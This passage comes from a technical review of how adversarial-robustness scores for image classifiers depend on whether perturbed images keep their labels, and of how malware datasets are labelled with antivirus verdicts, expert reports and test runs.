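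The usual bound for ImageNet is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench in Bunzel's July 2026 data is a MeanSparse network with an AutoAttack score of 62.12%. This score may also be too high, since later attacks reduced MeanSparse's scores on both CIFAR datasets.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher figure that is not on that list, 71.0% under AutoAttack, with 83.9% on unaltered pictures. The network has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion pictures from the web. To reduce the computation needed, Wang, Li and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then trained briefly on larger pictures with a three-step attack. The network was trained only against L∞ changes, but it also scored 70.4% against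 L2 changes and 46.7% against L1 changes. The previous best L∞-trained network scored 56.2% against L2 and 33.8% against L1, so scale seems to help against kinds of change that are absent from training, though the L1 score is still far below the other two.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered pictures, but they rarely say what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel worked out the difference for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. He compared them with the best ordinary model on record and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last two columns give the average shortfall in percentage points:

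| Test | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Below best ordinary model | Below similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary model exaggerates the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training, because many of the robust networks have older or smaller designs. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design in about half the cases and substituted a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 shortfall drops to 14.0 points and the ImageNet shortfall stays at 8.5. By Bunzel's count, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in the two L∞ rankings trained on extra data. Others,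 including the top CIFAR-10 network, trained on millions of synthetic images. Both kinds of addition probably raised the robust networks' ordinary accuracy, making the loss from adversarial training look smaller.

The most robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ bound average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13.1 points below. The ImageNet gap is smaller for the billion-picture network from 2024, whose 83.9% accuracy is 7.1 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison and slightly above the median ordinary model's 82.6%.

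### One label from start to finish

All of these calculations use the original picture's label, y. PGD raises the loss for y, and adversarial training trains the network to keep predicting y. AutoAttack counts any other prediction as a success, and certified accuracy compares the constant prediction with y. None of these methods includes a check that y is still the correct label for the altered picture.

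In some of the CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack produces, a permitted change seems to make a blurry horse look like a deer to most people. Adversarial training still pushes the network towards "horse" on such a picture. A certificate for "horse" that covers the change guarantees an invariance error, because the network keeps the label "horse" when most people see a deer.

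## When a permitted change alters what an image shows

Training a network to withstand attacks can make invariance errors like this one more common, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Their definitions use a labelling oracle O, which can also report that no label applies. They start from a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly. The attacker submits a version x* within distance ε of x.

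| | Classifier's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity error | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | No condition, but O(x*) = O(x) is the working assumption |
| Invariance error | f(x*) = f(x) | O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a real label |

A sensitivity error is therefore a change in the classifier's prediction on an image it first classified correctly, and it is not always an error under the error-region definition.

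The idea of an invariance error comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which set no limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker could replace an 8 with any ordinary 3 that the classifier misreads as an 8, so every misclassification would count as an invariance error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore restricted the change to a norm ball, as Tramèr and colleagues also do.

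### Why no single bound prevents both

In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel changes more pixels but leaves it a 3.

If the permitted set allows 20 changed pixels, it includes the 5, and a classifier that assigns the same label throughout the set labels the 5 as a 3, which is an invariance error. Lowering the bound to 19 excludes the 5, but the shifted 3 is also outside the set, so a classifier can misclassify it and still pass the test. Including the shifted 3 would require a bound well above 20, which would also include the 5.

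In general, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. If an image with the same label as x is farther from x than ε*(x), any bound large enough to include that image also includes an image with a different label.

Full robustness within a bound above ε*(x) forces an invariance error, but a bound below ε*(x) leaves a sensitivity error possible, not inevitable, since a developer can also train the classifier on shifted digits. So the argument limits what robustness inside a norm ball can guarantee, but it doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the two errors.

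The problem would disappear with a distance that matched the labels perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every picture with the same label as x is closer to x than every picture with a different label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier:

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Store one labelled example of each category, which means ten pictures for the ten digits.
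2. Measure the distance from a new picture to each of the ten, and give it the label of the nearest.
3. If the new picture is a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is nearer than the other nine. The same holds for every digit, so this classifier never makes a mistake.
4. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two pictures as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

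Alignment is a demanding condition, because every 3 in any handwriting has to be closer to the given 3 than any 5 is. An evaluator could accept a weaker condition, that the permitted set contains no wrongly labelled pictures, even if it leaves out many rightly labelled ones. The proof doesn't rule out such a set, but a test on it would miss any errors on the omitted pictures.

Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, and the edited picture was an L2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. Any dataset with small objects will contain cases like this, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

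### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues then used MNIST digits to measure how often a permitted change alters which digit people see. Their automated attack does not use the classifier. For each of 100 test digits, it searches rotated, shifted and resized versions of the training digits for a similar digit of another class, then moves the test digit's pixels as far towards that digit as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

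Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on the same new digit. The L∞ bounds are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Permitted change | Made by | Label changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

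A separate attack that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with an average of about 26 pixels changed.

One network in the study was certified to keep the right label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that bound, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The rates of disagreement, 37% and 88%, match the shares of images in the table for which people changed their label. The network kept the original label almost every time, as expected from its certificate, so it was wrong on nearly every image that had become a different digit.

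Networks without certificates behaved similarly. One trained with PGD at a bound of 0.3 kept the original label for 92% of digits under a PGD attack of that size. When people read an image altered within that bound as a new digit, the network never agreed with them, while an undefended network agreed 33% of the time. These percentages come from small numbers of images, but the pattern held across a range of training bounds. The larger the bound, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

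Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain why ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In this model, the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½, determines the right label. A second feature, x₂, is always +1 or −1. It has little to do with the label in general but almost always matches it in the dataset, because the dataset's makers left out unusual cases. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has nearly perfect robust accuracy, although the attacker can make it disagree with the right label on every input. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act like x₂, since it helps to predict an 8 and survives changes of up to 0.4.

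Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method reduced invariance errors while preserving robustness against sensitivity errors.

### Photographs that fooled the record network

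The MNIST bounds are much looser than those for photographs. A bound of 0.4 lets every pixel change by 102 steps out of 255, while the usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) assumed that changes of up to 8 steps never alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 picture. There were already signs that this might be wrong for robust networks. *RANDOM MASK* (2020) had reported that people could hardly recognise most of the altered images that fooled its network.

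Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on their own record-setting network, which classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a score of 73.71%. Three members of the research group labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the network, with no time limit, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe images, also labelled the pictures.

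Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. They call 39% of the invalid pictures deceptive, because most viewers made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

Removing the invalid images leaves 10,000 − 727 = 9,273 pictures, and the network's score becomes

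7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

The researchers also estimated how well people would do on the whole test. On average, the three people gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 pictures. Assuming that they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy is

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

On the valid pictures alone, the estimate rises to 96.46%.

### The predicted plateau

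The human estimate is close to the level at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect larger networks to stop improving. The prediction comes from a formula that they fitted to their trained networks' loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of internal values in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. For synthetic training pictures of perfect quality, the fit gives E = 0.48. The researchers convert loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a limit of 89.8%.

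The limit depends on the formula. An alternative formula in the same study gives E = 0.52, or about 87% on the same line. With one of the best image generators the researchers had, the first formula gives E = 0.56, or about 84%. All of these figures come from extrapolating the fit to networks vastly larger than any they trained.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that invalid images explain the plateau, because when a picture no longer matches its original label, people and networks can give that label only by luck. But the certified MNIST network gave the original label for 96% of images, even though people had changed their answer for 37%. A network can use cues to the original label that people miss or ignore, so human accuracy isn't a strict limit on a network's score against the original labels. The match between 89.8% and 90.46% is therefore suggestive but could be a coincidence.

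Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derived an upper limit of 67.49% for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They started from the uncertainty in the labels, which even the best classifier can't remove, and calculated how much it grows when neighbouring pictures blur into one another. The limit isn't directly comparable with the 90% plateau, which concerns accuracy under an attack.

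### How firm are the 727 and the 90%?

There were only a few viewers, and they were far from typical. They were on the team that built the network, they were familiar with CIFAR-10, and they knew from the instructions that the pictures had been altered. GPT-4 gave the original label for only 44.12% of the pictures, but its vote counted as much as a person's under the two-of-four rule.

That rule favors the original label. If all four viewers picked at random between "horse" and "dog", the picture would count as a valid horse 11 times in 16. One confident viewer could also outvote three who saw something else. Under a stricter rule, more than 727 images would probably have counted as invalid.

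But the attack may not be responsible for all of the invalid images. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions, and their accuracy on the attacked ones was 25% lower on average. This implies they misread more than a tenth of the pictures even without an attack. Pictures that fool a strong network are presumably harder than average to recognise in the first place, and a small change can make a barely recognisable picture unrecognisable.

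The 90.46% also depends on people labelling all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, over a third of the pictures received uncertain labels. Some people must have mislabelled those pictures, even if most were right. If the viewers misread 5% of the 7,371, their overall accuracy would be 86.8%.

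None of this casts much doubt on the basic finding. Viewers who knew the ten categories and had plenty of time still failed to see the labelled object in hundreds of pictures, though the exact number is much less certain.

### Changing the labels in training

Adversarial training can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after a ten-step training attack.

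Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the labels copied to such pictures as noise. They argue that this label noise helps explain why a network's accuracy under attack often starts to fall if training continues for too long. In one experiment, they altered a set of training pictures with an attack, kept the old labels and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The same decline appeared when the changes were large, but not when they altered the pictures with random noise instead, even at 80 steps out of 255. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't ask people what the altered pictures showed.

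Their remedy is to replace the copied label with the probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives, such as 70% horse and 30% deer. Addepalli and colleagues use a similar idea for changes of up to 16 steps, which they accept will change some labels. Their training alternates between two kinds of altered picture. The network has to keep its prediction for pictures that stay close to the original, as measured by a perceptual distance. For pictures from an attack without that restriction, it is trained to match a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a more heavily altered version.

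Their larger CIFAR-10 network scored 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8 steps, compared with 56.17% for an earlier method with almost the same ordinary accuracy. But AutoAttack uses the original labels, so this gain doesn't show that the network changes its answer when people do. Both remedies also use a network's predictions in place of human judgement, which is risky because Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers agree with people much less often than people agree with each other.

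### Changing the score

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and change how they treat invalid images in the test. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the options work out as follows:

| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove them | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Relabel the deceptive ones, remove the ambiguous ones | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.10% |
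| Attack those pictures again, allowing only valid images | 7,371 to 8,098 / 10,000 | 73.71% to 80.98% |

Removing the invalid images favours the network that was attacked to produce them. By construction, that network got all 727 wrong, so removing them takes away none of its correct answers and raises its score. Suppose a second network also scores 73.71% on the full test but fails on different images, and is right on 73.71% of the 727. Removing them takes away 536 of its correct answers and leaves its score at 73.71%, almost six points behind the first network. A fair comparison would need invalid images from attacks on both networks.

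Relabelling counts the network as correct on about 284 deceptive images because most people agreed with its answer. The error-region definition requires this. But Bartoldson and colleagues had people check only images the network had got wrong under the original labels, so relabelling could only raise its score. When Tramèr and colleagues relabelled digits regardless of the network's answers, the certified network's accuracy on the automated images fell from 96% to 63%.

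A dispute over a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how much relabelling a few pictures can matter. The defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of a network. It scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced these scores to 11% and 14% with an attack designed for the defence.

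In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found a bug in an earlier version of an attack on a defence Fort had co-developed. The bug let changes to an image reach up to 160 steps instead of the permitted 8. Fort also argued that some attacks that succeeded within the limit shouldn't count as failures of the defence. A lecture audience saw two altered pictures and chose a category for each from a short list. Most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had.

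Two selected pictures and a short list of answers can't show how common such cases are. People would have to agree with the network's label on well over half of the pictures counted as errors to bring the CIFAR-10 score back from 11% to 62%. Zhang and colleagues, who corrected the bug, looked at some of their altered pictures and found meaningful changes in some, such as a cat turning into a dog, but not in others. They also warn that a network can respond to features people recognise and still have very little robustness.

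### Limiting attacks to valid images

Bartoldson and colleagues recommend attacks that produce only valid images. These test the network more stringently than removing pictures does. AutoAttack may have turned a particular horse into something unrecognisable, but another permitted version could still look like a horse and fool the network, and removing the picture doesn't test for that. The score stays at 73.71% if such a version exists for all 727 pictures and rises to 80.98% if it exists for none.

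The attack program would need a test for which images are valid. A perfect test would itself have to recognise what a picture shows, so in practice the program has to use an approximate one. If the test is too strict, it rejects valid images that fool the network, and the network looks more robust than it is. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast pictures tend to lose their label at smaller bounds than high-contrast ones. An evaluator could therefore lower the bound for faint pictures, which would remove some invalid images but also weaken the attack on those pictures.

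People can instead check at least a sample of the results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports such a check for an attack that lays geometric masks over photographs. Six people chose among ten categories without a time limit and averaged above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. With only 25 pictures per level, the check could easily have missed a small share of invalid images.

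*SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a protocol for larger, statistically sound human studies of attacks that have no norm bound. The protocol measures whether people notice that a picture has been altered, not whether its label still fits. A photograph with a geometric mask over it would fail that check, even though nearly everyone can still name the object.

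## Where the label "malicious" comes from

People can usually label a photograph by looking at it. Labelling a program as malicious takes more work, and the answer is occasionally ambiguous, because harm isn't visible at a glance, no procedure can recognise it in every possible program, and it sometimes depends on what the user agreed to. These difficulties don't show that malware has no human reference label.

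### Harm that nobody can see at a glance

A program may contain two million bytes, and the few that encrypt a victim's files look like the rest, so an analyst cannot identify them at a glance. It takes far longer to convert the bytes into readable instructions and work through those, or to run the program and watch what happens.

Some photographs need the same kind of work. For example, annotators identified a snake in ImageNet by tracing where the picture came from. Looking at the image is the easiest way for people to supply a reference label, but they can use other methods.

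### A question that no program can always answer

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who did some of the first research on computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. A virus here means a program that copies itself into other programs. The proof assumes that such a decision program exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Call the decision program D. By assumption, D always finishes and is always right.
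2. Imagine a program P that contains D and applies it to P's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops and never copies itself. If D answers "not a virus", P copies itself into other programs.
4. D is therefore wrong about P whichever answer it gives, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument resembles Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide for all others whether they ever finish. It works equally well for other kinds of harm, because "copies itself" in step 3 could just as well be "encrypts the user's files". (A real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive search could settle the question in principle, but it would take impossibly long.)

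The theorem rules out a perfect labelling program, but files can still have correct labels. For example, P either copies itself or doesn't, and anyone who knows D's answer can work out which. A labelling program could also be right about most files and answer "unsure" about the rest. A benchmark of three million files is finite, so analysts could in principle check the files one by one.

The result matters more when an attacker can rewrite a program freely. Cohen's construction tailors P to D, much as an evasion attack tailors a file to a detector. Any automatic procedure for labelling altered programs will mislabel some or leave some undecided, and an attacker who can submit any program could submit one of those.

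### One file, two labels

A remote-administration tool lets someone control a computer and see its screen from another machine. A company's technicians might use one to repair an employee's laptop with the employee's agreement. If a stalker secretly installs the same file on a partner's laptop, it is spyware. The bytes and the behaviour are identical, and the only difference is whether the laptop's user knew and agreed.

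For such files, the labelling oracle c has no single right answer, because its only input is the file. An evaluator can add information about who installed the file, label it by its most common use, or give it a category of its own. *MH-1M* (Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, has a "riskware" category for programs with legitimate functions that people can misuse. It holds 9,022 apps, all of which still count as malware when the collection's labels are reduced to two. Another 59,065 apps, about half of the collection's 119,094 malicious apps, are adware, which shows unwanted advertisements. People could reasonably disagree about whether the user of a free app has agreed to the advertisements.

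Ransomware doesn't raise this problem, since practically nobody agrees to have their files encrypted for a ransom. Defining malware by intent and consent therefore leaves only some programs in dispute, though there may be many of them in collections with this much adware.

### What experts and test runs can establish

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, needed files whose labels didn't come from antivirus products. They made 120 new files by disguising the code of four known ransomware programs with protection tools that legitimate developers also use. They ran each file by hand in a virtual machine and confirmed that it still encrypted files and displayed a ransom note. They chose ransomware partly because this check is easy. For harmless files, they relied on knowing where the code came from. They compiled 156 programs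 from source code, nearly all from two public projects, and made 80 more by disguising a text editor and a sorting program of their own.

A test run can show that a program is able to do something suspicious, such as encrypt files, but it can't show that a program is harmless, because the program may need something that the test environment lacks. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had records of test runs for 3,893 of the malicious Android apps in *AndroTruth*, a collection of apps described in expert reports. About 97% of the collection's apps request permission to use the internet, but only 30.8% of the test runs recorded an app looking up an internet address. Bai and colleagues attribute the low rate of network activity to the test environment's limited connection.

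Experts can establish more in a written report, such as what a program steals and which older program it descends from, but such reports are few and take time to produce. Bai and colleagues built AndroTruth from 276 reports that 42 companies and independent analysts published over almost ten years. It has 8,172 labelled apps, while EMBER2024 has millions of files. More than a quarter of the AndroTruth apps appeared in a public report over a year after someone first submitted them to VirusTotal, a scanning service that collects antivirus verdicts.

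Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, labelled 200 Android apps by hand to test other ways of labelling.

### Counting antivirus verdicts

Researchers who need labels for a million files usually use VirusTotal. A user submits a file, and about 60 or 70 antivirus engines each return a verdict. VirusTotal doesn't combine the verdicts into one label, so most researchers choose a threshold t and call a file malicious if at least t engines flag it.

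One app in AndroTruth belongs to PixPirate, a family of banking malware, and had only seven flags. It is malicious at a threshold of 4 and harmless at a threshold of 10. Suppose a detector flags this app, and an attacker then alters it so that the detector calls it harmless. With a threshold of 4, the attacker has evaded a correct detection. With a threshold of 10, the detector was wrong to begin with and the alteration has corrected it. An expert report settles this case in favour of the lower threshold, but most files have no expert report. (No threshold is low enough for every file, since some apps in another family, Gigabud, had no flags at all.)

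The date of the scan can matter as much as the threshold. Salem and colleagues found two apps with the same code, but a public dataset had labelled one malicious and the other harmless. In scans from 2013, 14 engines had flagged the first and none had flagged the second. When the researchers resubmitted both in 2018, 17 engines flagged each. By April 2019, the counts had dropped to 11 and 10. The "harmless" app had been adware all along, but a rule that requires half of the engines to agree would still have labelled both apps harmless.

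Some researchers instead trust a few engines with a good reputation. Hurier, Allix and colleagues, in *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions*, consider both methods biased, because hand-picking engines implicitly ranks them and a plain count gives each engine's decision equal weight.

### A year of daily scans

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they turned verdicts into labels, 50 labeled a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it. Of all 115 papers, 104 used verdicts from only one point in time.

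Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files that VirusTotal had first received on 31 August 2018, had them scanned every day for just over a year, and compared the verdicts of 65 engines. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times and reversed 68% of these changes the next day. About two thirds of all changes followed an update to the engine. In another 15%, the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans, for reasons Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain.

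Waiting for the verdicts to settle didn't help much. After 50 days, only 9.4% of the files had verdicts that all 65 engines would keep until the end of the study.

Counting verdicts smooths out most of these changes if the threshold is neither too low nor too high. With a threshold of one, the most popular rule in the survey, 41.6% of the files were labeled malicious on some days and harmless on others. The figure fell to 3.1% with a threshold of two, but rose to 30.2% at 40 and 45.0% at 50. Zhu and colleagues also followed 2,071 Android apps for 46 days and again found that most changes were short-lived.

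A stable label can still be wrong, and engines that agree may not have labeled the file independently. Among six engines with different names, any two had nearly identical records for 98% of the files on average. A single decision shared by these engines could therefore meet a threshold of four engines.

Some of this agreement arises because products share an engine. ZoneAlarm, for example, uses Kaspersky's. Other engines may react to the same outside blacklists at different speeds. Krisiloff's *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once* describes a feedback loop in which engines can learn from each other's verdicts because VirusTotal makes them public.

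On the files with known labels, many engines mistook disguised harmless programs for malware. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the 80 disguised harmless programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines flagged almost none of the 156 undisguised harmless programs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these engines treat disguised code as a sign of malice without analysing what it does. Several reputable engines, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, seemed to rely heavily on this sign.

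No threshold worked well when the harmless files were disguised. The threshold had to be between about 45 and 55 for at least 95% of the files labelled malicious to be malicious, and thresholds in that range caught only around half of the ransomware. Any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well when the harmless files were undisguised, so the best threshold depends on what kind of harmless files a dataset contains, which a researcher may not know in advance. All the disguised files came from four ransomware programs and two harmless ones, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other software.

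Even two products from the same company can label a file differently. Zhu and colleagues tested the desktop products of 36 companies that also have an engine on VirusTotal. On the two sets of disguised ransomware, a company's desktop product and its VirusTotal engine disagreed about 25.4% and 29.2% of the files on average. The desktop products mostly raised fewer false alarms but missed more malware.

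### The threshold of 4 in newer datasets

Two large Android datasets from 2025 both use a threshold of 4, but they treat the apps below it differently. MH-1M counts every app with fewer than four flags as harmless. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, a collection of about a million apps, call an app harmless only if it has no flags, and they discard apps with one, two or three. The same scan can therefore lead to several different labels:

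| Rule | 2 flags | 7 flags | 17 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one engine | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| LAMDA | Discarded | Malicious | Malicious |
| MH-1M | Harmless | Malicious | Malicious |
| At least 10 engines | Harmless | Harmless | Malicious |
| At least half of 60 engines | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 10 reduces the number of apps labeled malicious in LAMDA by 58%, from 369,906 to 155,376.

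Haque and colleagues then tested whether the number of flags affects how well detectors perform. They built ten versions of the dataset, each containing the harmless apps and only the malicious apps with one exact number of flags, from four to thirteen. They scored detectors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malicious apps a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. On apps from the same period as the training data, one detector scored 0.85 with the four-flag apps and 0.86 with the ten-flag apps. Haque and colleagues conclude from the average scores that the threshold has little effect.

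But these scores measure agreement with the engines, so they can't show which labels are right. Haque and colleagues had also discarded the apps with one to three flags, which are probably the most doubtful.

Bragança and colleagues recommend a threshold of 4 because it gave the best overall results in an earlier study, in which they labelled a smaller dataset with each threshold from 1 to 8 and trained a classifier on every version. This method favours labels that are easy to learn, which can include consistent mistakes. If engines always flag disguised code, even when it is harmless, a classifier can learn to do the same and score well against labels that contain the same error.

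Salem and colleagues' hand-labelled apps provide a better test. On apps developed in 2019, thresholds of three and four engines gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or a requirement that half of the engines agree. However, the accuracy of fixed thresholds changed within four months as VirusTotal's scan results changed.

Salem and colleagues propose training a model to turn a VirusTotal report into a label, and retraining it from time to time. On the hand-labelled apps, the model was more consistent than fixed thresholds. But its training data consisted mainly of clear cases. At least half of the engines had flagged each malicious app, and none had flagged the harmless ones.

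Over longer periods, the number of flags on an app changes much more than its label. When Haque and colleagues compared old and new verdicts, 2,985 (0.8%) of LAMDA's malicious apps had no flags left. But for 34,481 of the 44,383 malicious apps from 2013, the number of flags had risen by more than half. A rise that large can push an app over a 10-flag threshold that it did not meet at first.

Krisiloff notes that engines improve over time on average, so the later verdict is probably better. But Bragança and colleagues could rescan fewer than 200 apps a day with one VirusTotal access key, and at that rate rescanning all of MH-1M would take more than 18 years.

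### Tools that agree and experts who disagree

Bai and colleagues compared labels from antivirus engines with expert reports, but the labels were family names, such as Godfather or PixPirate, which group related malicious programs. Engines often use different names for the same family, so researchers rely on tools that reconcile them.

Two of these tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, each named a family for 7,243 of the AndroTruth apps. In 1,838 cases, or 25.38%, the tools agreed with each other but not with the expert reports. For example, both often labelled Godfather apps as Cerberus, the older banking malware that Godfather descends from. Both tools work from the same engines' verdicts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a name is right.

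Bai and colleagues also trained two existing classifiers on labels from different sources and tested them against the expert labels. These are the results for one of them, Meta-MAMC, and the other did about as well:

| Source of training labels | Correct family name | Grouping score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reports | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| ClarAVy | 60.3% | 87.2% |
| AVClass2 | 55.8% | 84.6% |
| Kaspersky's engine alone | 44.3% | 77.5% |

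The grouping score measures whether the classifier puts apps from the same family together, whatever name it gives them. This score falls much less than naming accuracy, which drops from above 96% to about 60%, so a large part of that drop comes from different naming rather than incorrect grouping.

The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. For the apps that ClarAVy had named, Bai and colleagues replaced expert labels with random wrong ones at the same rate that ClarAVy disagreed with the experts. Meta-MAMC still named 92.4% of the test apps correctly when trained on these labels, compared with 62.4% when trained on ClarAVy's. Random errors partly cancel out during training, but a classifier can learn a recurring error.

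An engine can give an app the wrong family name and still correctly flag it as malicious. The engines did well at flagging malware, as AVClass2 and ClarAVy each reported no malicious detection for only 37 of the 8,172 apps (0.45%). But AndroTruth contains only malware that analysts have written about, so vendors have had time to update their engines to detect it. It has no harmless apps, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

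Experts also disagree with each other. Kaspersky calls one app Youzicheng in its report and IBM calls it Cookiethief, and the reports emphasise different behaviour. Bai and colleagues couldn't tell which name was right, so they left the app out, along with three others whose names they couldn't reconcile. They also warn that experts may consult the same antivirus products that their reports are used to check. Still, analysts who put an app in different malware families agree that it is malware.

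### Why rescanning can't settle the label of an altered file

In an evasion test, the evaluator needs a label for a file that an attacker has just altered. VirusTotal can't provide a reliable one, because the alteration may cause both its antivirus engines and the detector under test to misclassify the file.

Suppose 40 engines flag a piece of ransomware and only three flag the altered version. The attacker may have fooled the engines, or may have broken the ransomware. An increase in flags is just as ambiguous:

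| What the alteration did | Number of flags | Right label for the altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the engines, but the ransomware still works | Falls | Malicious |
| Broke the ransomware | Falls | Harmless |
| Disguised the code of a harmless program | Rises | Harmless |
| Added something malicious to a harmless program | Rises | Malicious |

The problem may be worse if the detector was trained on engine verdicts, such as the labels in EMBER2024. It may have learned to make the same mistakes as the engines, and an alteration that exploits one of those mistakes could fool both. A person who checks an altered photograph of a horse is a more independent judge, because people don't learn what a horse looks like from a classifier's training labels.

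Fooling dozens of engines is harder than fooling one detector, and antivirus companies keep updating their products. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that scanning a file later rather than immediately helps catch missed malware but does little to reduce false alarms. Detection of their disguised ransomware improved over about three months. By then, 75.4% of the engines caught nearly all of the files in one set, but only 24.6% did so in the other. False alarms about their disguised harmless programs changed much less.

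Anyone who tests a detector on altered malware therefore needs evidence of what the altered program does. Zhu and colleagues got this evidence by running their disguised ransomware.

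## When an altered program still counts as the same malware

An altered piece of malware is still malware if it does the same harmful thing as the original. Ransomware, for example, is malicious because it encrypts people's files without their agreement. If an evaluator runs an altered version and sees it encrypt a folder of files, they can label it malicious without consulting an antivirus product. Research on evading malware detectors relies heavily on this argument, which lets researchers keep the original label if they show that the behavior is preserved.

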